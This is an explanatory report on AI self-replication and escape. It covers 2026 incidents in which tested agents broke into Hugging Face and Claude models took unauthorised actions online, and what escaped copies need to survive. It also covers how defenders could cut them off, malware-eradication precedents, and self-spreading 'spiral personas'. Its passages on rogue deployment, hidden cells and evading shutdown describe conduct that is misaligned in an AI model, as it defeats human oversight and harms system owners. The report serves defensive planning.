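Isolation matters most during testing. To find out how well a model can hack, a company may switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, give it tools and tell it to break into something. Only the isolation of the test environment and the agent's own restraint then keep it to its practice targets. Even excellent security around the stored weights would not stop the agent from reaching other targets, because it can act on the outside world without moving its weights.

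In 2026 this isolation failed at more than one company. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In Anthropic's three cases, Claude models reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. So a developer can secure its own data centre and still depend on an outside tester to set up a network correctly, or to judge well whether a test needs internet access.

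Nothing in these accounts shows that an AI system's weights, or a working copy of it, got out when its actions did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its 18 August statement on the response to the Hugging Face incident, neither reports such a loss nor rules one out. Anthropic described unauthorised access to other people's computers, which is a step towards replication but well short of it. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and how close one model came to obtaining money. Both questions bear directly on replication, because a model that can reach its own weights and pay for a server has much of what it needs to copy itself.

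According to the same letter, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. If the review found every incident, three in that many runs is about one in 47,000. The risk in any single run is very low, but over this many runs, an environment that is safe only when the agent behaves well will eventually fail.

In response, OpenAI now requires stronger isolation around any program that a model writes and runs, and has designed its network so that breaking into one part does not by itself give access to the internet. It has also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

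An hour is quick by the standards of corporate security, but the Palisade agents took about that long to produce a complete copy with weights. An agent that copied only its text files could finish well before anyone looked. Monitoring at this speed can limit how far an escape goes, but preventing one must depend mainly on the barriers.

### Weights that are already public

Everything so far assumes that the developer has kept the model private. Once a company has published a model, RAND notes, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The developer can't recall the file, and it can't cap the model's traffic or watch what the model does on other people's machines.

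A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over how the model behaves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without involving the developer, Z.ai. CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model this way can bypass its safeguards or completely remove its tendency to refuse requests. A developer's promise that its model will not copy itself therefore applies only to the version it published.

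This can happen against a developer's wishes. Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, but in March 2023 the weights appeared online, where anyone could take them. People copied the file because they wanted it, without any AI system's involvement, and each new holder could pass it on. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024. Meta deliberately published later versions, including the Llama 3.1 model that copied itself in the first Fudan tests.

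Unlike a leak of access, a leak of weights can't be undone. In April 2026, contractors used a stolen key to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and no one had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, shutting them out would have left them with a working copy.

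One benefit of publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can examine it more freely than a closed model. Pan and colleagues could test whether a model copied itself because they had its weights, and CAISI did not have to rely on the developer's word about GLM-5.2. But publication is hard to reverse whatever its benefits, so a developer would have to know before release that the model cannot replicate, or that it would do little harm if it did. The improvement that Air and colleagues measured between successive Qwen models suggests that such assurances may not hold for long, especially since users can keep improving a published model's harness.

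### What full prevention would cost

Containing every AI system that can replicate itself would require every developer to guard its model weights against states as well as criminals. Each developer would also have to run its tests, training and internal agents in isolated environments, monitor them closely, and hold its contractors, cloud providers and outside testers to the same standard. None could publish the weights of a model that can replicate itself. These protections would have to continue after a model lost its commercial value, because it could still copy itself.

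Even then, people would still know how to build such systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A new developer could use those methods to train a comparable model and then decline to follow the rules.

The standard is so demanding because every developer has to succeed. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of getting through a year without losing a dangerous model, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60% over one year and 21% over three. Raising each developer's yearly chance to 99% would raise the three-year figure to 74%. If one developer deliberately published a dangerous model's weights, the chance would fall to zero.

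OpenAI says that its new standards for research environments have brought "great cost and delays". It paused part of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August many pieces of work were still waiting to move to the more secure environments. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would spend another $200 million on monitoring them.

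Isolation may be even more burdensome. Anthropic wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. That is encouraging, though the prototype work had focused on computing and left matching physical security for later. RAND's experts disagreed on whether a company would have to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A developer that did so alone would probably fall behind its rivals, which is Anthropic's stated reason for refusing to act unilaterally.

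Partial prevention is much cheaper and still worth having. The most capable models are closed, and open models trail them by some months. Good security at a handful of companies can therefore keep the most dangerous potential replicators off other people's computers for a while, even if weaker models are already circulating.

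## What do escaped copies need, and who could deny it to them?

An escaped copy needs a computer, a model, a network connection and, unless it steals all of these, money. METR calls the danger "rogue replication" and defines it as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. Most of those resources come from companies that could refuse to supply them. The effect of a refusal depends mainly on whether the copy brought its own model.

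### The cost of staying alive

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) treats income as the main condition for independent growth. A system that can always earn enough to rent its GPU can keep running, and one that earns more can pay for copies. The paper uses a round figure of a dollar an hour for the rent, or $720 for a 30-day month.

The cost of running a copy depends on the size of the model. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in the Palisade tests, fits on a single large GPU, so at Segerie's price of a dollar an hour it would have to earn $720 a month. The 122-billion-parameter model from the same tests would need two GPUs. The largest models need far more. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Wijk considered a model with 10 terabytes of weights, spread over 20 machines with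 eight H100 GPUs each. He thought an ordinary data-centre connection between the machines would probably be just fast enough. Renting those 160 GPUs at Segerie's price would cost about $115,000 a month. A population of copies using 10,000 GPUs would have to pay $7.2 million a month, and an H100 may well cost more than a dollar an hour.

An agent that copies only its text files avoids most of this. It needs no GPU, some hosting companies offer small servers for free, and its main expense is renting its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes early attempts to get agents to support themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many fail and some succeed, though the essay warns that real earnings are very hard to tell from hype. It predicts that agents will compete well at any task they can do, because they can work for much less than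 a person.

That comparison leaves out competition from legitimate agents, which companies can run on the same models or better ones and which don't have to hide. Competition should push the price of their work down towards the cost of the computing power, leaving little for an escaped copy with extra expenses. Fraud and stolen computing power therefore look more dependable than honest work. A copy might also find a sponsor. The essay mentions a developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents, and an agent with such a backer would not need to earn anything at first.

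### Could current systems manage it?

In November 2025, METR thought rogue replication was very unlikely to happen soon. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treated rogue replication as one of two developments that could enable an AI takeover. The other was AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's deliberately aggressive projection of OpenAI's progress put the time horizon at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Even then, METR expected agents to fail more than half the time at jobs that take an expert over 20 hours. One of its examples was setting up a system that runs a language model and keeps going when hardware fails. A population of escaped copies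 with its own weights would have to do this.

METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than in tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. An escaped copy would also have to cope with police and fraud investigators, so METR thought it would need to be much more reliable at much more complex work.

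This argument was careful, but METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, and OpenAI had to approve the text. The forecast also assumed no sudden breakthrough and covered only the six months to about May 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion, although about a different situation. METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months.

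A rogue deployment of this kind has an easier start than an escaped copy because it can use the company's GPUs without paying rent or moving the weights past an upload limit. But a single company controls everything it depends on and can switch it off once someone finds it. The report therefore does not directly revise METR's view about survival outside the company. It is also weaker as evidence because any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central.

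The Hugging Face break-in a few months later showed that agents could coordinate and get into a real company's systems. That makes METR's earlier doubts about whether agents could handle messy real-world work less reassuring. It is weaker evidence about whether agents could keep stolen machines for months once the owners were trying to get them back.

### Who could cut them off

Before anyone can cut off an escaped agent, someone has to notice it. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such an agent, if it does nothing obviously illegal, is just another web application that calls a language model. The essay suggests that hosting companies could watch for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but many legitimate servers do that too.

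Suppose there are a million legitimate agents and 1,000 escaped ones, and a detector finds 90% of the escaped agents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 900 escaped agents and 10,000 legitimate ones. A host that deleted every flagged server would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. It would do better to ask for a responsible owner and delete the server only if nobody suitable answered. Most legitimate agents have someone who can reply, but an escaped agent with a human accomplice does too.

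Once someone has found an escaped copy, the companies that could act against it differ a good deal in how much they can do.

| Who could act | Agent renting a closed model | Open-weight copy on rented GPUs | Open-weight copy on hijacked or privately bought hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Can delete the server, but the files are easy to move | Can delete the server and the weights on it | Little |
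| Model providers | Can close the account or block its requests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payment and cryptocurrency services | Can stop payment for both the model and the server | Can stop payment for the server | Can hinder purchases, but hijacked machines cost nothing |
| Chip sellers | Nothing | Can refuse hosts that don't check their customers | Can refuse new sales, but can't recall old chips |
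| Network operators | Can block known addresses | Can block known addresses | Can block known addresses and isolate infected devices |
| Makers of devices and software | Can fix flaws that give agents access to servers | Same | Can fix the flaws that let copies in |

Model providers are best placed to stop an agent that rents a closed model. The agent has to send the provider a request each time it decides what to do next, so closing its account stops it until it finds another model. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent in early 2026, which meant that few companies had to cooperate to cut an agent off. The essay predicted that this would change as more models, including open ones, became good enough. Agents might also make their requests harder to recognise.

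A copy that carries an open-weight model does not depend on a company that could refuse it access to the model. An agent could instead rent an open-weight model from one of the many companies that host such models. It would still depend on a provider, but one provider's refusal would matter less if another offered the same model.

Hosting companies can act against both kinds of agent. Deleting a server does more damage to a copy with large weights, which has to find another suitable GPU and transfer or download them again. An agent with 50 kilobytes of text can keep spare copies almost anywhere. In the essay's view, host shutdown works well against an agent on the open web with an ordinary host, but much less well against one spread across many machines with no central operator. A project called Moltbunker claims to let agents run and replicate on such a network. The essay says Moltbunker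 is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that something similar could plausibly work within a year of the essay's writing.

Payment companies can block cards fairly easily. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, and the author is unsure how difficult it would be to shut down a token completely, since agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could stop the old ones. But a token is useful to an agent only if somebody accepts it, and the exchanges and hosts that take cryptocurrency could still refuse it.

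Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers would help in a similar way. An escaped copy would have to find a person willing to lend their name, or forge or steal an identity, though the checks would not identify an AI system directly. Wijk wrote in the discussion of Segerie's essay that he could buy or rent GPUs from many places with very few identity checks. If only some countries required such checks, copies could rent elsewhere. The checks would still be worth having if they made renting slower, more expensive or easier to trace.

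Controls on chip sales are slower to take effect, because large numbers of untracked gaming and data-centre GPUs are already in circulation and sellers can't take them back. Such controls could limit how much a rogue population grows later, particularly if it needs new chips to run larger models.

Network operators can filter traffic or block addresses regardless of which model an escaped copy uses. They can do this quickly once they have an address, but the copy can change its address, and broad filtering would also interrupt legitimate agents.

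For copies on hijacked devices, such as the television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's tests, device makers matter more than banks or cloud companies. They could require a login for remote access and keep supplying security updates. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that defenders could also exploit weaknesses in an agent's own software to shut it down, although developers are patching the popular frameworks quickly.

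### Removing copies faster than they appear

None of these companies could find every copy, but they may not have to. Suppose each copy produces 0.5 new copies a month on average, while defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.4 per copy per month. The population then grows at a net rate of 0.1 a month and doubles in about seven months (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9). If defenders raise the removal rate to 0.6, the net rate becomes −0.1 and the population halves in about seven months.

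In general, if each copy produces b new copies a month and defenders remove copies at a rate of d, a population that starts at N₀ reaches

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

after t months, and R is b/d. For a population that starts with 1,000 copies:

| New copies per copy per month | Removal rate per month | R | Copies after a year | Trend |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 3,320 | Doubles in 6.9 months |
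| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 301 | Halves in 6.9 months |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 165 | Halves in 4.6 months |

The defenders in the second row succeed even though they miss many copies every month. At a removal rate of 0.6, about 45% of the copies running at the start of a month are gone by the end of it. Suppression is possible because this rate shortens the average copy's life to 50 days, compared with 75 days in the first row.

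In the third row, defenders get no better at finding copies but halve the rate at which new ones appear, which helps more than raising the removal rate to 0.6. Checking identities, blocking payments and repairing devices can therefore be as useful as takedowns, even if these measures never remove a running copy.

The example also shows how much an open-weight model can matter. Suppose that agents depend on a host, a payment service and a model provider, that each independently cuts off copies at a rate of 0.2 a month, and that losing any one is fatal to a copy. The total removal rate is 0.6 a month, and the population shrinks. If the agents switch to an open-weight model that they run themselves, no model provider can cut them off. The removal rate drops to 0.4 and the population starts to grow, even though the host and the payment service still cut off copies at the same rate. In practice,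 the switch would also raise the agents' hardware bill, which might slow their copying enough to offset some of the gain.

These rates won't stay fixed, because agent files change and the versions best at surviving will become more common. A takedown method removes the copies most exposed to it and leaves the others to multiply. A removal rate of 0.6 might therefore fall towards 0.4 unless defenders keep changing their methods. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts, model providers and financial companies plan their response before any such population appears, because an early population could be much easier to stop.

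Suppression is also slow when R is only a little below 1. In the second row, a population of 1,000 would take nearly six years to fall to about one copy. If the defenders lost interest after the first year and removals dropped back to 0.4, the remaining 301 copies would grow back to about 1,000 in another year.

### Could hidden cells survive?

The arithmetic treats all copies as equally easy to find. People in the 2024 LessWrong discussion disagreed about what would happen if some were very well hidden.

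Segerie, who worked at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, thought that an AI system able to replicate and adapt fully outside human control would take the world past a point of no return. Shutting down the internet would be ruinous, since supply chains depend on it. Restarting every cloud provider would not be enough, because people could download the model again, or copies could lie dormant on private computers. A population that survived in even one place could spread again. He expected its size to level off eventually, but compared it to an endemic virus that is hard to get rid of. He did not expect the first such systems to be deadly, and was very unsure when they would arrive, suggesting anything from six months to five years.

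Critics of the essay replied that such a population would always be at a disadvantage. It would have to live on the fringes of society and spend much of its effort avoiding detection, while leading AI companies used far more GPUs to improve their models, so the escaped systems would fall behind. If the population grew large enough to catch up, it would be spending a lot of money and attracting police attention. The critics accepted that crime is hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop criminals from paying for large amounts of computing power. They worried more about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks.

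Wijk, who does threat modelling at METR, defended a narrower claim than Segerie's. He thought AI systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. They could obtain GPUs through intermediaries and front companies, and find data centres in some countries whose operators asked few questions. If governments closed those off, the systems could set up small sites themselves. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the others. He pointed out that insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

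However, Wijk agreed with the critics about size. He did not claim that rogue systems could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as governments and companies handled newer and better chips more carefully. He also didn't think that survival alone would let them take over or do great damage.

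So the two sides were partly arguing about different aims. The critics argue that defenders can suppress a rogue population, keeping it small and backward, while Wijk argues that they may not be able to find the last cells, which they would have to do to eradicate it. Both can be right, and the evidence from 2024 doesn't contradict either.

Wijk's argument works better for small models than for large ones. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so his 160-GPU installation for a 10-terabyte model would draw around 112 kilowatts before cooling. That is a lot of electricity and heat for an ordinary office, and the chips would be expensive to replace after a raid. A cell running a 27-billion-parameter model on one GPU would be much easier to hide. Small cells are therefore likely to survive longer than large ones, but they would have to run weaker models, at least until small models improve.

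Even a few such cells could spoil a campaign that seemed to be succeeding. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies are fairly easy to find, and reproduce and disappear at the rates in the second row of the table. The other 100 are hidden and copy themselves cautiously, at a rate of 0.1 a month, while defenders remove them at only 0.05 a month. The total falls to about 400 after a year and a half, so the defenders appear to be winning. It then rises, passing 600 by the end of the third year, when almost all the remaining copies belong to the hidden group. To keep the total shrinking, defenders need R below 1 among the hardest-to-find copies as well as on average. The same problem arises for copies in countries that refuse to cooperate.

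The hidden group in this example grows slowly, doubling about every 14 months. Whether that is dangerous depends on how fast other AI systems improve. If AI companies keep improving their models quickly, a population stuck with old models and few GPUs should matter less each year. If governments agreed to slow AI development, the same population might have time to improve itself and catch up. The critics answered that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue systems' computing power. That is probably true of large installations, which need many of the same chips that a slowdown would have to control. The argument is less convincing for single GPUs, because a government could enforce a limit on large training runs without knowing where every gaming computer is.

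## Has anything that spreads like this been eradicated?

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-spreading AI system from the internet. The closest precedent is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer. Defenders have often stopped outbreaks of such software from growing but have rarely eradicated them. Of five famous outbreaks, only the first clearly disappeared.

| Outbreak | How it spread | Size at its height | Later size |
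|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Software flaws and weak passwords on Unix machines | About 6,000 machines, a rough guess | Gone within days |
| Conficker, from 2008 | A Windows flaw, weak passwords, USB sticks | Over 7 million in October 2009 | Nearly 1 million six years after the outbreak |
| Mirai, from 2016 | Factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and video recorders | 600,000 in November 2016 | 100,000 in February 2017; a variant still active in 2024 |
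| WannaCry, 2017 | A Windows flaw | Over 200,000 computers | Still circulating years later |
| Emotet, seized in 2021 | Mostly email attachments | Over a million computers | Spreading again within a year |

### Why most of them lasted

Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released his worm in November 1988. Programmers at several universities worked out how it operated and circulated fixes within days. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and closing the flaws it exploited kept it out. The fixes reached nearly all machines on the internet because most then had a professional administrator, an advantage defenders did not have in any later outbreak.

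WannaCry checked a particular web address before it ran, and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the first day, which largely stopped the outbreak. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many owners never installed it, and versions without this check kept spreading among their machines.

Conficker is the best documented of the five. Microsoft had patched the flaw about a month before the worm appeared, yet some 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Every day, each infected machine generated a new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them, so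 the defenders had to block them all. Software companies, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed a working group to do this. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries.

The group largely kept the author from controlling the botnet, though a few errors let the author update nearly a million machines. It had less success cleaning the infected machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes the group's chairman, Rodney Joffe: "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died". Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, puts the number of machines still infected in late October 2009 at more than seven million.

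*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the worm's decline in 62 countries for almost six years. This was possible because infected machines kept contacting the addresses that the defenders had taken over. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country they then fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infections would take roughly 30 years to fall to one. The worm's makers had abandoned it long before, so infections fell at this rate without anyone trying to counter the cleanup.

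In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows did. The owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than others to replace or upgrade them. Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the rate of decline. With so few centres to study, they could have missed a modest benefit. They found that the worm's peak was about 5.5 times higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software than in those with little, after allowing for differences in technological development. People who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. They conclude that updates which need no action from the owner are among the strongest tools available.

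Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had made it harmless. If so, they left a weakness in place, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. Changing and shared addresses make that figure uncertain. In 2016 and 2017, the security company Trend Micro was still detecting Conficker more than 20,000 times a month. That count covers only Trend Micro's products, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier totals.

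Mirai declined much faster. It shrank from a peak of 600,000 devices to about 100,000 in three months, halving about every five weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, found that it had taken over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device kept its weak password, so another copy could take it over again.

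By then, nobody could withdraw Mirai itself, because its source code had appeared on a public forum in September 2016 and competing operators had turned it into dozens of variants. Identifying its author in January 2017 couldn't undo that, just as arresting a developer wouldn't recall an open-weight model. In November 2024, a Mirai variant was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in video devices that were no longer supported, according to Shadowserver (2025), a non-profit that tracks such threats.

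Emotet depended on its operators' servers, which police could seize. *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts that authorities from eight countries took the servers and made arrests in 2021, but Emotet re-emerged within a year. Arrests also did little against Conficker, which was already declining when police caught several people linked to it in 2011.

Taking over a central control point was the fastest way to stop these outbreaks from doing harm. However, the machines stayed infected, and people were still free to start again. Patching lasted longer, but only on machines whose owners installed the patch or whose software updated itself.

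### Would AI copies be easier to remove?

A self-replicating AI would be easier to eradicate than Conficker in one respect. Conficker could stay on a computer for years because it caused the owner little trouble, whereas an AI copy that carries its own weights ties up an expensive GPU. Large GPUs also tend to belong to organisations with professional administrators, which makes them more like the machines the Morris worm infected in 1988 than like a neglected home computer. The advantage would be smaller for a model spread across cheap television boxes, whose owners might notice only slow video.

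An agent that rents its model is closer to Emotet. Closing its account could stop it just as suddenly, but the agent could return through another provider.

Self-contained AI copies would be harder to count than Conficker infections. Defenders could measure Conficker because infected machines kept trying to reach its author at addresses the defenders controlled. An AI copy that can plan for itself does not need to contact anyone for instructions. Defenders might then have to estimate the population from the copies they happened to find, and could easily mistake a well-hidden population for a shrinking one.

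The most serious difference is adaptability. Conficker gained new ways to spread only when a person wrote a new version, and its major updates came weeks apart. An AI copy could devise a new attack straight away, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly contrasts computer viruses, which replicate easily but can't adapt, with self-copying agents, which might do both. Conficker's decline of 37% a year may therefore be too optimistic a guide, because the worm had stopped changing by then. For now, though, the models that adapt best are mostly large and so easier to notice.

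### Drastic options

If ordinary removal failed and the copies threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider more extreme measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three, chosen because they could work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI system that had spread across the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. Only a threat that serious would justify the damage these measures would cause.

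The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But each pulse would be close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

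Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and concrete and masonry also give some protection, so data centres could be among the better-shielded targets. The power grid would probably be damaged more. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. And if the AI system restored itself from backups, people would have wrecked the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer notes that defenders who know which data centres matter would do better to cut the power to them.

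The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it, and each has a serious weakness:

- **Routing.** The large networks that carry traffic between other networks could stop announcing their routes. Nearly all of them would have to do so together, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. If they all stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But software can use the numerical addresses directly.
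- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, however, as well as satellites and private links.

Shutting down the internet would harm everything that relies on it, including banking, public safety and industrial control systems. It would slow the spread of copies without removing any, so people would have to organise the clean-up with no internet. Conficker makes this drawback look especially serious, because automatic updates, among the most promising tools against it, reach computers over the network that a shutdown would disable.

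The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread by themselves and use up the computing power that the rogue copies need, while "hunter/killer AI" would find the copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Hunter/killer AI would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that the necessary restrictions could make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. But its operators could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could get into.

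Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Software that evicts other software has some precedent. Mirai shut down rival infections on the devices it captured, including other versions of itself, but the devices remained under the control of whichever infection won. Digital vermin could likewise remain on the devices they clear. Vermeer treats a built-in off switch as desirable but optional, partly because the rogue system might find it and use it. Without one, defenders could be left with a new self-spreading program to remove, and the record of the past four decades suggests that this could take a very long time.

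Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. But he chose to consider only measures that one country could take quickly and that would work everywhere, which excluded local steps such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres. His pessimism therefore doesn't extend to a coordinated campaign of many such steps. He argues that planning with other countries beforehand could make rapid local and national responses possible, and these would do far less damage.

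### Preparing for an emergency

Some of this planning has begun, at least among researchers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, covers the subject. RAND has also run an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs they identified was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response would depend on it. If a hostile state had released the agents, for example, asking that state to help shut them down might be pointless. RAND is a think tank, so the exercise doesn't commit any government to a plan.

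The Conficker Working Group's experience offers more practical guidance, because the group had to respond to a real outbreak. It began as an informal group of volunteers and relied partly on personal contacts to alert the US government. The Rendon Group recommends an official warning channel, a paid staff of two or three people to track the work, and closer contact between governments and companies. Its interviewees also wanted more attention to cleaning infected machines from the start, though some doubted that anyone could have cleaned them all. These preparations are cheap compared with anything in Vermeer's paper. A group with the same contacts could also begin removing AI copies while there were still few of them.

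## How do AI systems spread through people, and what would slow it?

An AI persona spreads through people who share seeds, the prompts that call it up, so there is no infected machine to patch or restart, as there would be with a worm. The best-known case is the wave of "spiral personas" in 2025, named after a symbol that recurred in their messages.

### The wave of 2025

Adele Lopez documented the wave in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). After news reports about people losing touch with reality while using chatbots, she looked by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites to learn what the chatbots were doing in those conversations. Some cases involved psychosis, but far more often she found people posting on behalf of a chatbot character that claimed to be self-aware and talked constantly about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

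Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few after that, and then a surge at the start of April. Nearly every case traced back to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had released in May 2024. The surge began weeks before the 28 April update that many people blamed, which made GPT-4o notoriously flattering. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March. The feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats came out on 10 April, also slightly too late to explain the start, though users often credited it.

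A typical case began when a user reported that their AI had "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started from a seed. By May the user was posting introductions for the persona, usually with a long statement the AI had written, and posting less about their earlier interests. Users called the pairing of a user and an AI persona a "dyad", and many described it as a friendship or a romance.

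In the next stage, users took up projects. Some wrote and tested new seeds. Others made "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to bring it back in a new chat or on another company's model. Many founded a subreddit (a forum within Reddit), a chat server or a website. Some campaigned for AI rights, and some wrote manifestos meant to enter the training data of later models. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing that a person had written. Moderators of ordinary subreddits soon shut these posts down, which often prompted the users to start their own subreddits, where they pasted in their personas' replies to one another. Lopez notes that the timing varied a lot and that she put the stages in this order partly for the narrative.

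CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update from March 2026, puts the share of cases that reached a project at about 30%. That is high, given how much work a project takes.

Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, which people in these forums disliked because it was less prone to such "awakenings". About half of the seeds produced a persona of the right kind, but this figure is very rough because she tried so few. Three successes in six tries, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Still, her test shows that seeds could work on a model other than the one where most personas first appeared.

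### Did people spread it, or did the model?

According to CivAI, the personas usually appeared without any seed. Lopez also noticed that users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were their own, which suggests that many had arrived at the same themes separately. The personas may therefore have come from a common source, GPT-4o, rather than spreading from one user to another.

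Research on AI agents gives some support to this reading. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread from agent to agent and found the same talk of resonance, continuity and consciousness. The researchers used a language model to write messages, then selected those that spread best. Talk of resonance appeared in 29% of newly written messages and 22% of selected messages, so selection can't explain why it was there. Several other models produced similar themes when asked for such messages. A seed may therefore carry very little information and mostly call up a character that the model was already inclined to play. One commenter on Lopez's essay compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they were already able to.

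People may still have contributed to the spread. Users wrote, tested and posted seeds, and some seeds worked. But the timing of the surge fits a change in the model better than it fits a chain of copying, which would normally build more gradually.

### How good is the evidence?

Reddit posts come only from people who choose to write them, so they miss anyone who keeps a persona private or who tries a seed and loses interest. This weakens Lopez's list of risk factors, which includes heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism, because the list may partly describe who writes about such experiences on Reddit. To show that any of these raises the risk, she would need to compare the users she found with similar people who were not affected. It is also hard to tell from a post how much of it the person asked for.

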